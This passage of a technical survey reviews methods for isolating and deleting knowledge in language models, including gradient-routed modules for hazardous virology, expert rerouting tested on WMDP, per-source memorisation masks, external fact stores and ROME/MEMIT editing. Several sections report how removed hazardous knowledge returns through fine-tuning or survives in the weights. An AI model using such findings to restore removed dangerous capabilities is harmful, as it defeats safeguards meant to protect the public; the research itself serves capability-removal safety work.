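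Masking removed more biology than a filter that discarded three neighbouring subjects, and it kept more of those subjects. A likely reason is that articles on medicine contain a good deal of biology, which absorption draws into the reserved parameters while the rest of each article trains the retain parameters. But the neighbouring subjects lost 38% under masking, compared with 7% when the biology articles were dropped (middle row), so masking also removed much that a doctor or chemist would want to keep. In the bilingual model, filtering could remove as much as masking only if it caught every Spanish story. Masking is therefore most attractive when the unwanted text is hard to find and missing some of it would be serious.

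This version works for deletion but works poorly as a switch for turning biology knowledge on and off. Even with the reserved parameters in place, the model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, because so few neurons could learn from biology articles. Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser version with 256 reserved neurons per layer, in which biology articles could also update the token embeddings and the weights that carry the MLP's output. Its penalty on biology was 30% before deletion and 88% after. The looser version was much better at biology before deletion, but the deletion removed less.

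### Modules that a developer can switch on

In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, set out to build a model that is good at a subject when a switch is on and lacks it when the switch is off. Their method is called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. It adds a small extra MLP for each sensitive subject beside the ordinary MLP in every layer. The layer's output is

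h_out = Σ m_i E_i(h_in).

Here E₁ is the ordinary MLP, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 if the corresponding E is on and 0 if it is off. The ordinary MLP is always on. With four subjects and only virology switched on, m = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), so the output is the ordinary MLP's output plus the virology module's. The ordinary MLP, the attention heads and the embeddings form the core, which all subjects share.

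Three settings control the training:

- Auxiliary spread, p_as, applies to text from a sensitive subject. The core and the matching module both run, and the module always learns. The core learns with probability p_as.
- Core robustness, p_cr, applies to general text. The core always runs and learns. With probability p_cr, one randomly chosen module runs and learns too, so that the core performs well whichever modules are on.
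- Auxiliary factor, p_af, is how often text from a sensitive subject comes up, relative to its natural share.

Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio, which is close to the reverse of a compute penalty. They fit a curve L(s) to the loss of an ordinary model at each training step s. The ratio is L⁻¹(ℓ)/L⁻¹(ℓ₀), where ℓ is the loss of the model under test and ℓ₀ is the final loss of the ordinary model. Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and ends with a loss of 2.00 on virology papers. If the model under test has a loss of 2.10, which the ordinary model reached at step 6,000, the compute ratio is 6,000/10,000 = 0.6.

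In this example, a ratio of 0.6 means the error is only 5% higher, because progress late in training is slow. A ratio of zero is not a realistic target, because a model that has never read a virology paper still learns English and the conventions of scientific writing from other texts, and both help it predict virology papers.

### Stories, then scientific papers

The first test used two million children's stories on 48 topics and a model with 26 million parameters. The model had a separate module for each of four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, and a core trained on the other 44. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering and with MaxEnt, a method that tries to unlearn a topic after training. They also compared it with low-rank adapters (LoRA), small trainable additions to the weights of a frozen model. For this, they trained a model on only the core stories, froze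 it, and then trained a separate adapter on each of the four topics. The last column shows results on the removed topics after brief retraining on them.

| Compute ratio | Core topics | Topic kept | Topic removed | Removed, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

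GRAM came within 0.02 of filtering in every column and needed one training run instead of five. One prompt described a boy called Samuel waking before dawn to a whirring sound outside. With the alien module on, the model continued the story with a small, glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, the story was still coherent, but Samuel saw tiny robots working in the fields. The filtered model also put a robot in its story.

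Roland and colleagues then trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens from each of four specialised fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again roughly matched filtering on general text, on the fields it kept and on the fields it removed. Switching off a module raised the loss mainly on technical words, such as "latency" and "viral" in a sentence about herpes, and hardly raised it on grammar words.

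LoRA did about as well as GRAM in this experiment, which weakens the case for GRAM, the more complicated method. LoRA's frozen base model never trains on text labelled as sensitive, so LoRA gives a stricter guarantee when the labels are complete. GRAM was better at combining fields. With all four modules on, it performed the same on virology as with the virology module alone, while LoRA got worse at everything when its four adapters were added together. One GRAM model can therefore serve 16 combinations of the four fields. Roland and colleagues do not yet know why GRAM's modules combine better.

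Roland and colleagues also trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping sensitive text at 1% of the amount of general text. As the models grew, the compute ratio for removed subjects fell with both GRAM and filtering, while performance on general text did not get worse. They suggest that small models improve on virology papers mostly by learning general English, whereas large ones also learn virology itself, which a model cannot learn from other text.

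Despite this trend, larger models are still better at a removed subject in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues point out in their plain-language account. The compute ratio measures how far a model falls behind an ordinary model of the same size, and that gap grows as models get larger. A developer who fears that a model will cross a fixed threshold of danger needs to know its absolute ability.

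In the largest run, at 5 billion parameters, GRAM did unexpectedly well on the subject it kept. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients from small batches, which let the modules learn more from their own subjects. In a separate test at 200 million parameters, the same change raised the compute ratio for kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio for removed subjects at about 0.7. The anomaly therefore doesn't undermine the removal results, although the results for the two largest sizes come from one run each.

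### What still reaches the core

In GRAM, the general-purpose weights, or core, also learn from some of the sensitive data. The share of sensitive batches that updated the core, p_as, was 0.3 for the stories and 0.5 for the scientific papers. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes these weights as temporarily frozen while the model learns from virology text, but this was true for only about half of the virology batches. The 800-million-parameter model trained on each virology paper about three times, so the chance that a given paper updated the core at least once was 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%.

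Roland and colleagues allowed this because sharing improves the model. They varied p_as in the story experiment:

| Compute ratio | Core never learns from sensitive text | Core always learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Core topics | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Topic kept | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Topic removed | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Removed, then retrained | 0.78 | 0.97 |

At the settings used, therefore, the core probably contains some of the sensitive subject, and deleting the module removes only the additional knowledge stored there. The close match with filtering on removed topics, 0.77 against 0.78, does not rule this out, because GRAM's core was slightly weaker overall, which could offset the effect of a small amount of leftover knowledge on its score. The retraining result is more reassuring. A core that still held much of the topic should have recovered further than the filtered model, and GRAM's core did not.

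Both results are averages over many words. A model could learn one dangerous procedure from a few papers with almost no effect on its average loss. For that kind of content, a developer would want p_as at or near zero and would have to accept a weaker model. GRAM makes a subject largely removable without much harm to the rest, but it does not guarantee that the subject has no influence on the remaining model's answers.

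### Moving knowledge in a finished model

These methods require training from scratch, which is no help to someone with a finished model. Jin, Ma and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tried to adapt the idea in October 2026, in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. They worked with three mixture-of-experts models, in which a component called the router chooses a few experts for each token. Their method, REX, has three steps:

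1. In each layer, find the eight experts that hazardous text uses most in excess of general text. Add a copy of each as a new expert, and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, while general text runs without them and updates only the old ones. Two extra penalties train the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts and keep general tokens away from them.
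3. Delete the new experts. Then clean up what is left with RMU, an existing unlearning method that pushes the model's internal vectors for hazardous text towards a random direction.

The table gives accuracy on the multiple-choice biology questions in WMDP, where guessing scores 25%. The fine-tuning in the last two rows used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, from which Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science material.

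| WMDP biology accuracy | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted, no clean-up | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Clean-up only, on the original model | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| Deletion and clean-up | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Deletion and clean-up, then fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the experts restored, then deletion | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

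Deleting the new experts left much of the knowledge in place, and the clean-up alone lowered the scores more than the deletion alone. Jin and colleagues still argue that the new experts hold the knowledge, because putting them back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. That gain probably overstates how much of the knowledge they hold. In Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the score by 15 points before the clean-up and by 32 points after it, although the clean-up had not changed those experts. A plausible explanation is that the clean-up disrupted the path through the old experts, and restoring the new ones let the model avoid that path and use knowledge stored elsewhere, such as in the attention layers.

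The fine-tuning results support the same conclusion. After REX, fine-tuning on data that contained little biology raised Qwen3.5's score from 32.4% to 63.0%, so the weights must still have held much of the knowledge. REX did much better when Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the model with the new experts in place and deleted them afterwards. That order suits a company that does its own fine-tuning before release. Someone who downloads the released model would fine-tune it without the experts, which is closer to the test where the score rose to 63.0%. Even in that test, REX did better than the clean-up alone, after which fine-tuning returned Qwen3.5 to 78.8%.

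The harm to general ability was moderate. Jin and colleagues report that deleting the new experts changed Qwen3.5's accuracy on the academic test MMLU by less than three points. Compared with the original model, before the experts were added, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.2% on MMLU and from 85.8% to 83.3% on GSM8K. The worst case was Gemma 4 after cybersecurity was removed, where GSM8K accuracy dropped from 71.4% to 53.6%, though fine-tuning brought it back to 69.9%.

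### Labels, model size and measurement

All of these methods need labelled examples of the subject, which are hard to find. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of those it flagged were relevant, so filtering with it discarded more than 8% of the training data.

Supporters of gradient routing reply that absorption makes incomplete labels tolerable. Roland and colleagues tested this by training a 400-million-parameter model with half the labels hidden. On unlabelled text, they ran and updated the core and every module. For removed subjects, the compute ratio was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or LoRA. For general text, it was 0.96 with GRAM and 0.99 with filtering. This result is the strongest practical argument for GRAM, because real labels are never complete.

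However, the hidden half of the labels was chosen at random, so every kind of virology paper still had labelled examples. Real classifiers miss some kinds of text more than others. A dangerous detail in a memoir or a forum post may look nothing like a virology paper, and the virology module may not respond to it strongly enough to absorb it. Roland and colleagues list this kind of error as an open question. The spread from "California" to "Oregon" suggests that absorption can extend beyond the labelled examples, but it does not show how far.

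The models trained from scratch are also small. The favourable trend up to 5 billion parameters partly addresses this concern, and *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports using gradient routing in fine-tuning at 32 billion, though for behaviours rather than subjects. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not applied it to any production model and is unsure whether it ever will. Nobody yet knows whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Ordinary fine-tuning restored biology knowledge in REX, which is a reason for caution, although REX started from models in which knowledge was already mixed.

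Most of the evidence comes from measuring loss rather than scoring answers. Roland and colleagues argue that loss predicts task performance well, and Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for meaningful tests of hazardous knowledge. Shilov and colleagues did check whether a few extreme errors caused the higher loss on biology, and found that the increase was spread over many words. The exception is REX, for which Jin and colleagues scored answers, but all their hazard questions were multiple choice. Elhelo and colleagues found that a model can lose a fact in one question format and keep it in another, so results from a single format are weak evidence of removal.

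### Subjects that overlap

Better labels and larger models may not help if the unwanted subject shares most of its content with one that people need. Much of what someone must know to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Cloud and colleagues argue that gradient routing could remove a narrower set of abilities than filtering can, so the model would lose less biology for the same gain in safety. They accept that removing an ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on it. Roland and colleagues go further and concede that some subjects may be impossible to separate by any method, including filtering.

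The results so far show considerable overlap between subjects. Removing one also damages its neighbours, as Cammarata's account would predict. Masking biology on Wikipedia led to a 38% compute penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment. In REX, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in accuracy after hazardous biology was removed. Intern-S2 scored 68.2% on those subjects after deletion and clean-up, compared with 85.8% after clean-up alone, while its accuracy on all other subjects differed by only a point.

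GRAM's results are less informative on this point. Its score for general text is an average over web pages, code and papers of every kind, so a serious loss in immunology would barely change it. A direct test would be to switch off the virology module and ask the model about vaccines, immune responses and the treatment of viral disease.

Cloud and colleagues suggest keeping the reserved region when the drawbacks of deleting it are too great. The developer could monitor the region for strong activity, as a sign that the model is drawing on the sensitive subject, and then restrict the answer to authorised users. This monitor would miss any knowledge of the subject stored in the core, so it would work best with the strict training that makes the model weaker.

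## Separating one source's details from knowledge that many sources share

Requests to remove content often concern a single document rather than a whole subject. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* gives the example of a newspaper that asks a developer to remove one investigative article on corporate pollution. The removal should delete the whistleblowers' names, which appeared only in that article, but keep environmental law, which many other documents describe. GRAM and selective gradient masking remove whole subjects, and using them for single documents would be impractical because each of several million documents would need its own module.

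### Memorisation sinks

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan first tried a strict form of gradient routing in *Memorization Sinks*. Repeated passages updated only a reserved set of MLP neurons, and all other text updated only the remaining neurons. The model got worse at predicting new text, because most of its neurons learned nothing from the repeated passages. Deleting the reserved neurons also did more damage the longer the model had trained, because they had stayed active while the remaining neurons were learning, and the remaining neurons had come to depend on them.

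Their solution changed only which neurons were active, without blocking any gradients. In their small model, 70% of the MLP neurons were always on, and the other 30% were the sinks. Each passage had an ID number that switched on the same subset, about a third of the sinks, every time the passage appeared.

A story's details collect in its sinks because other stories overwrite the sinks less than they overwrite the shared neurons. Suppose that each time a story appears, the shared neurons and the story's sinks each correct a quarter of the remaining error on some detail. Before the story returns, training on other stories erases 80% of what the shared neurons hold of that detail, but only 10% of what the sinks hold, because few other stories use the same sinks. After the first round, the shared neurons hold 5% of the detail and the sinks 22.5%. As the error shrinks, each appearance of the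 story adds less to the shared neurons, but they still lose 80% of what they hold between appearances. After many rounds, they hold about 2% and the sinks 68%. Without sinks, the shared neurons would settle at about 6%, and if the sinks lost nothing, the shared neurons would end up with none of the detail. General knowledge stays in the shared neurons because other stories reinforce it instead of overwriting it.

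Ghosal and colleagues tested this on 20,000 children's stories that the model saw once and 100 that it saw 128 times. With all the sinks removed, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model, and better than one trained without the repeated stories. An ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories was close to zero. With the sinks removed, the model's loss on them was about 66% as high as that of a model that had not memorised them.

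The isolation was therefore incomplete, even in larger models. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The method also needs consistent ID numbers. It tolerated errors in 10% of them but worked much less well with errors in 50%. A news story that many websites copy under different addresses could cause the same problem, because each copy would have different sinks and only the shared neurons would be trained on every copy.

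### One mask for each source

Memorisation sinks remove all memorised text at once. In June 2026, the same researchers adapted the design to remove one source at a time, and called these models natively unlearnable, or NULLs. The source's identity, such as an article's title, seeds a random number generator that picks its sinks. The list of active neurons is called the source's mask. Titles come with the documents, so nobody has to label the text by subject.

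Ghosal and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, treating each of about six million articles as a separate source. Each MLP had a backbone of 500 neurons that were always on and a pool of 8,000 sinks, of which each article used 100. Two articles therefore share 1.25 sinks on average, and about 75,000 articles use each sink, so no sink is private to one article. But only one article in 80 disturbs a given sink, while every article disturbs the backbone.

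To "unlearn" an article, they ran the model with the mask of the most similar other article. They then measured what the model still knew with fill-in-the-blank questions and a score called the truth ratio:

TR = P(right answer)^(1/length) ÷ average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length)

The length is the number of tokens in the answer, and the exponent keeps long answers from scoring low just for being long. Suppose the right answer has two tokens and a probability of 0.09, so its adjusted score is 0.3. If three plausible wrong answers have adjusted scores of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, their average is 0.15 and the truth ratio is 2. The model counts as knowing the fact when the ratio is above 1.

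They also trained a model without the target articles, and used it to divide the facts into three kinds:

| Kind of fact | Where it appears | Model trained without the article | NULL with the article's mask off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | One article | Does not know it | Mostly loses it |
| Inferred | One article | Gets it right anyway | Keeps it |
| Shared | Several articles | Knows it | Keeps it |

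An inferred fact is one that a model can work out or guess from other text. If only one article mentions that a poet born in Lisbon spoke Portuguese, a model that never read that article would probably still name the language correctly.

The NULL's average truth ratios were close to the retrained model's for all three kinds of fact. The retrained model's scores determined which facts counted as unique and which as inferred, so its results were guaranteed to fit those two categories. The NULL's results had no such guarantee, which makes the match more convincing. Two standard unlearning methods, gradient ascent (which trains a model to predict the unwanted text badly) and negative preference optimisation (NPO, a gentler variant), did much worse. They damaged facts in related articles about as fast as facts in the target.

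In a second test with a larger source, Ghosal and colleagues trained another model on web text sorted into 5,000 topic clusters, and added the seven Harry Potter books as one more cluster. Given the opening words of the first book, the model continued with Hogwarts and Madame Maxime when the books' mask was on, and with a city council meeting when it was off. With the mask off, the model's loss on the books matched that of a model not trained on them. It also resisted prompts optimised to extract the text, and after further training on part of the books, it learned the rest no faster than the model not trained on them. The same further training reversed NPO within ten steps.

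### What the masks leave open

The separation seems to do little harm to general ability, at least on easy tests. The NULL averaged 0.560 on four benchmarks, compared with 0.555 for an ordinary model of the same size and 0.375 for guessing. On one of the four, Winogrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, the NULL scored 0.530 and the ordinary model 0.510, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. None of the four requires long chains of reasoning, so the results can't show whether a larger model would reason as well with its knowledge divided this way.

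A more basic difficulty is choosing a mask for every prompt. In the Wikipedia tests, the experimenters supplied the right one. In ordinary use, the system would compare the prompt with a summary vector for each source and pick the mask for the closest match. A question that combines details from two articles would get only one of the two masks, and Ghosal and colleagues leave such questions to future work. This limits the model's ability to reason with what it has learned, even when nobody has removed anything.

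Switching a mask off also leaves the article's details in the weights. Anyone who has the weights, the title and the random number generator can recreate the mask. The alternative is to set the article's 100 sinks to zero permanently, but other articles use them too. Each deletion removes a random eightieth of the pool, so about 55 would destroy half of it. Permanent deletion therefore looks practical for a few large sources, such as a publisher's whole catalogue, but not for thousands of separate requests.

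Facts the model can infer from other documents stay in it by design, because the goal is to match a model that never saw the source. This standard is reasonable for copyright, but less reassuring for someone who wants such a fact removed because it is private.

### Moving facts into a separate store

Sinks still mix many sources in the same neurons. Other designs keep facts in a separate store, which the model queries as it runs. These designs differ mainly in what the model uses to look up facts.

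A memory layer replaces an MLP with a long list of trainable key vectors, each paired with a value vector. It finds the keys most similar to the model's current internal vector and adds up their values, weighted by similarity. Checking a million keys for every token would be slow, so *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) introduced a shortcut that splits the vector in two and compares each half with about a thousand half-keys. Combining the two lists gives a million possible keys for about two thousand comparisons. In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) used this method to add 128 billion memory parameters to a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

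Engram, a design from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, looks up rows in a large table using only the last two or three tokens of text (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*). A fixed formula turns those tokens into row numbers, so the model always fetches the same rows after "Princess of Wales", for example. It then compares the rows with the residual stream and scales them by a number between 0 and 1, so that it can ignore rows that don't fit the context.

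In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) sorted 3.2 billion training documents into 16 clusters, divided each into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this to make four levels. Each cluster has its own extra MLP neurons, and the model loads the neurons for the clusters that match the topic of the whole prompt. Their smallest model had 160 million permanent parameters and loaded 18 million more from a bank of 4.6 billion.

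The last design keeps facts as readable text outside the network. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write database queries mid-sentence. After "Napoleon was born on", the model queries his birth date, the database inserts "August 15, 1769", and the model continues. Training ignores the model's errors on the inserted words, so it does little to make the model memorise them. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written query with an internal vector from the model, which can carry more of the context.

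### Switching the store off

When Cheng and colleagues switched off Engram's table, the model kept 29% to 44% of its scores on factual questions but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the prompt contains the answer. They conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge. Another explanation is that the table mostly helps the model recognise names. A model that no longer recognises "Alexander the Great" can't answer questions about him, even if the facts are still in its other weights. The table's small gain on factual questions, described below, makes this explanation plausible.

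The test is also weak evidence about reasoning. The model always had its table during training, and Cheng and colleagues expected that removing it would make results on more complex tasks unreliable, so they focused on recall and reading.

Pouransari and colleagues avoided part of this problem by also training a generic block that the model could use in place of the matching blocks. In their model with 1.4 billion permanent parameters, using the generic block lowered the average on tests of specific knowledge from 54.9% to 51.3%, while the average on tests of common knowledge and reading fell only from 64.5% to 64.4%. The effect on rare facts can be much larger. When they cut off a smaller model's access to the best-matching sixteenth of the bank, its accuracy on the atomic numbers of the elements fell from 70% to 20%.

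For the database designs, the fairest comparison is with an ordinary model trained on the same text. Feldman and colleagues report these scores for models with 360 million parameters:

| Factual test | With the store | Store switched off | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.9 | 9.2 | 18.6 |
| PopQA (less well-known subjects) | 50.6 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| T-REx (completing a statement) | 54.5 | 33.3 | 50.5 |
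| FactScore (accuracy of biographies) | 33.3 | 16.2 | 11.9 |

With the store switched off, the model lost most of its score on TriviaQA and PopQA, but it still scored half as high as the ordinary model on TriviaQA and nearly as high on PopQA. Some of those answers may be lucky guesses, but the weights probably still hold a fair number of facts. Zhao and colleagues likewise accept that some knowledge remains in their model's weights.

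Deleting entries worked well in a controlled test. Zhao and colleagues used a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors and deleted the database entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test could not distinguish the model after deletion from one that had never seen those facts, and its other scores did not fall. However, they had annotated the whole dataset first, so the database contained every fact they wanted to delete. In ordinary text, the program that marks facts will miss some, and the model will learn those in its weights.

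### Whether reasoning improves

If storing facts takes up capacity that a model could use for reasoning, moving the facts elsewhere should improve its reasoning. Engram provides the strongest evidence for this. Cheng and colleagues compared a mixture-of-experts model with one that had fewer experts and a table of 5.7 billion parameters. Both had 26.7 billion parameters in total and used the same computation per token. The table raised accuracy on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, from 50.9% to 55.9%, and on the MATH benchmark from 28.3% to 30.7%. Factual recall improved less, from 48.8% to 50.7% on TriviaQA and from 19.2% to 19.4% on PopQA.

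Their explanation is that an ordinary model spends its early layers assembling common phrases. Earlier research found that one model needed about six layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" refers to a particular person. A table that does this work frees later layers for other tasks, and the vectors at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without it. This supports the idea that looking up routine patterns leaves more room for reasoning, but it is weaker evidence that moving *facts* out does so, since recall barely changed. The amount a table can replace is also limited. In smaller models, results were best when the table got 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive on any one token, and larger shares made predictions worse.

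The other designs offer less. Memory layers mostly improved recall. At one model size, Berges and colleagues found that a model with memory layers scored 28.1 on TriviaQA, against 19.9 for a mixture-of-experts model with somewhat more parameters. The gap was much smaller on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two facts, at 13.3 against 12.5. Performance also declined when the researchers replaced more than about three of the MLPs with memory layers.

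Pouransari and colleagues found preliminary evidence of a benefit. A model with 410 million permanent parameters, trained alongside a memory bank, scored 55.5% on common-knowledge tests using only its generic block, while an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text scored 53.2%. But the generic block added about 50 million parameters, which could explain some of the difference, and the tests measured reading and common sense more than reasoning.

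Zhao and colleagues moved facts out of the model and into a database, which neither helped nor harmed language understanding. Their largest model averaged 37.8% on five tests, compared with 37.7% for an ordinary model and 30.7% for guessing. Both models score too close to chance to show whether reasoning improved, and the researchers say that questions needing several steps are outside the design's current scope.

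## Whether locating a fact shows where to edit it

Memory layers and databases add a store of facts to a model. If the ordinary MLP layers already work as a store, an editor could find the entry for a fact there and overwrite it, without adding anything. The best-known editing methods rely on this idea. Later work found that where a fact seems to be stored is a poor guide to where an edit will succeed.

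### MLP layers as key–value memories

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) pointed out that an MLP has almost the same form as a memory layer. Each neuron's reading direction works as a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its writing direction works as a value. The paper conjectured that the value represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats all the neurons in a layer together. Its key k lists every neuron's activation at one token. The MLP's second weight matrix W turns the key into a value, v = Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the key at the last token of "Needle" should identify the subject, and the value should carry what the model has learned about it, including that it is in Seattle.

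### Causal tracing

To find which layers supply a fact, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save every internal vector.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so that the model loses track of what the subject is.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one vector, at one token and one layer, to its saved value.

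The effect of that vector is the probability of the right answer in the third run minus its probability in the second. Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.90 in the clean run, 0.02 in the noisy run and 0.46 after the restoration. The effect is 0.44, half of the 0.88 drop caused by the noise.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of these middle layers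 could store any fact equally well.

The average pattern seems robust. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same early MLP site in all four models it tested, which fill in masked positions instead of predicting the next token. The result for a single fact is much less stable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", but to layer 12 or 20 with other wordings. These are only a few examples, but they fit Elhelo and colleagues' finding that a model uses different components for the same fact in different question formats.

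### The ROME update

Meng and colleagues then changed facts by editing the weights at the traced site. Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), starts from the assumption that training has already fitted W to a large set of keys K and values V as well as possible. The edit should give the new key k\* exactly the new value v\*, and should otherwise disturb the old pairs as little as possible:

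minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*.

Let C = KKᵀ, which records how strongly the old keys use each direction. Because W is already the best fit, WC = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint with a vector of multipliers Λ changes this condition to ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

Requiring Ŵk\* = v\* determines Λ. The change is a rank-one matrix, meaning a single column times a single row.

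For a small example, let W be one row, (2, 0), and let the old keys use the first axis much more than the second, so that C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The new key is (1, 1), which currently gives 2, and the editor wants 12. Then C⁻¹k\* = (1/9, 1), the denominator is 10/9, and Λ = 10 ÷ (10/9) = 9. The change is 9 × (1/9, 1) = (1, 9), so the edited row is (3, 9) and the new key gives 12. The output for an old key along the first axis, (1, 0), changes only from 2 to 3. The output for one along the second axis, (0, 1), changes from 0 to 9, so the edit can badly damage a fact that relies on rarely used directions.

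In a real model, the key is the neuron activations at the subject's last token, averaged over various random texts placed before the subject. ROME finds the value by using gradient descent to optimize an MLP output until the model predicts the new answer. A second term in the objective discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower. When tested on 10,000 factual questions, with a separate edit for each, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

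### Spreading edits over several layers

ROME stores one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the main mathematical difference: ROME requires the new pair to fit exactly, while MEMIT adds the new pairs to the least-squares problem and accepts a compromise. If K₁ holds the new keys and R the gaps between the wanted and current values, the change to one layer is

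Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

In the small example, this raises the output for the new key from 2 to about 7.3 instead of 12, and disturbs the old keys less.

MEMIT also spreads its edits across several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It first finds the vector that the subject's last token should have after layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the difference between the current vector and this target, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the keys after editing each layer, because a change to one layer alters the input to the next.

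After 10,000 edits with real facts, GPT-J answered 96.7% of the edited questions correctly, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 ROME edits applied one after another, it answered 21.0% of the edited questions correctly, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 0.9%.

### Tracing and editing compared, fact by fact

The success of these edits seemed to confirm that the traced layers store the facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each fact, then used ROME to replace it with a false one at each of nine layers in turn. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit at layer 6, for example, should work best on facts with a strong tracing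 effect at that layer.

Locating a fact did not show where to edit it. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. Many facts seemed to be at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, yet edits within that range could still change them. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

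Those percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation probably came from failures at that one layer, and tracing had little left to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with measures that leave more room for differences, such as whether the edit carried over to paraphrases. They also tried MEMIT and ordinary fine-tuning, and several tasks besides inserting an error. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the tasks were:

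| Task | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer from the noisy run |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Make it answer "Spain" despite noise on the subject |

Across all methods and tasks, the tracing effect explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation. The link was strongest for fact forcing, which has little practical use but closely copies the conditions of tracing. Tracing was no better a guide for fact erasure, the task that matters most for removing content, than for inserting errors.

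Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues made a similar conjecture about the middle layers, but this one extends to layers further up and down the network. ROME makes overriding easy because it searches for any output that produces the new answer, whether or not the layer supplied the old one. Makelov and colleagues had a similar problem when their search found an effective direction in an MLP with random weights.

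A successful edit shows that editing a given layer can change the model's answer, but not that the fact was stored there. The old fact may survive in the layers that the edit overrides.

### Locating the lookup instead of the answer

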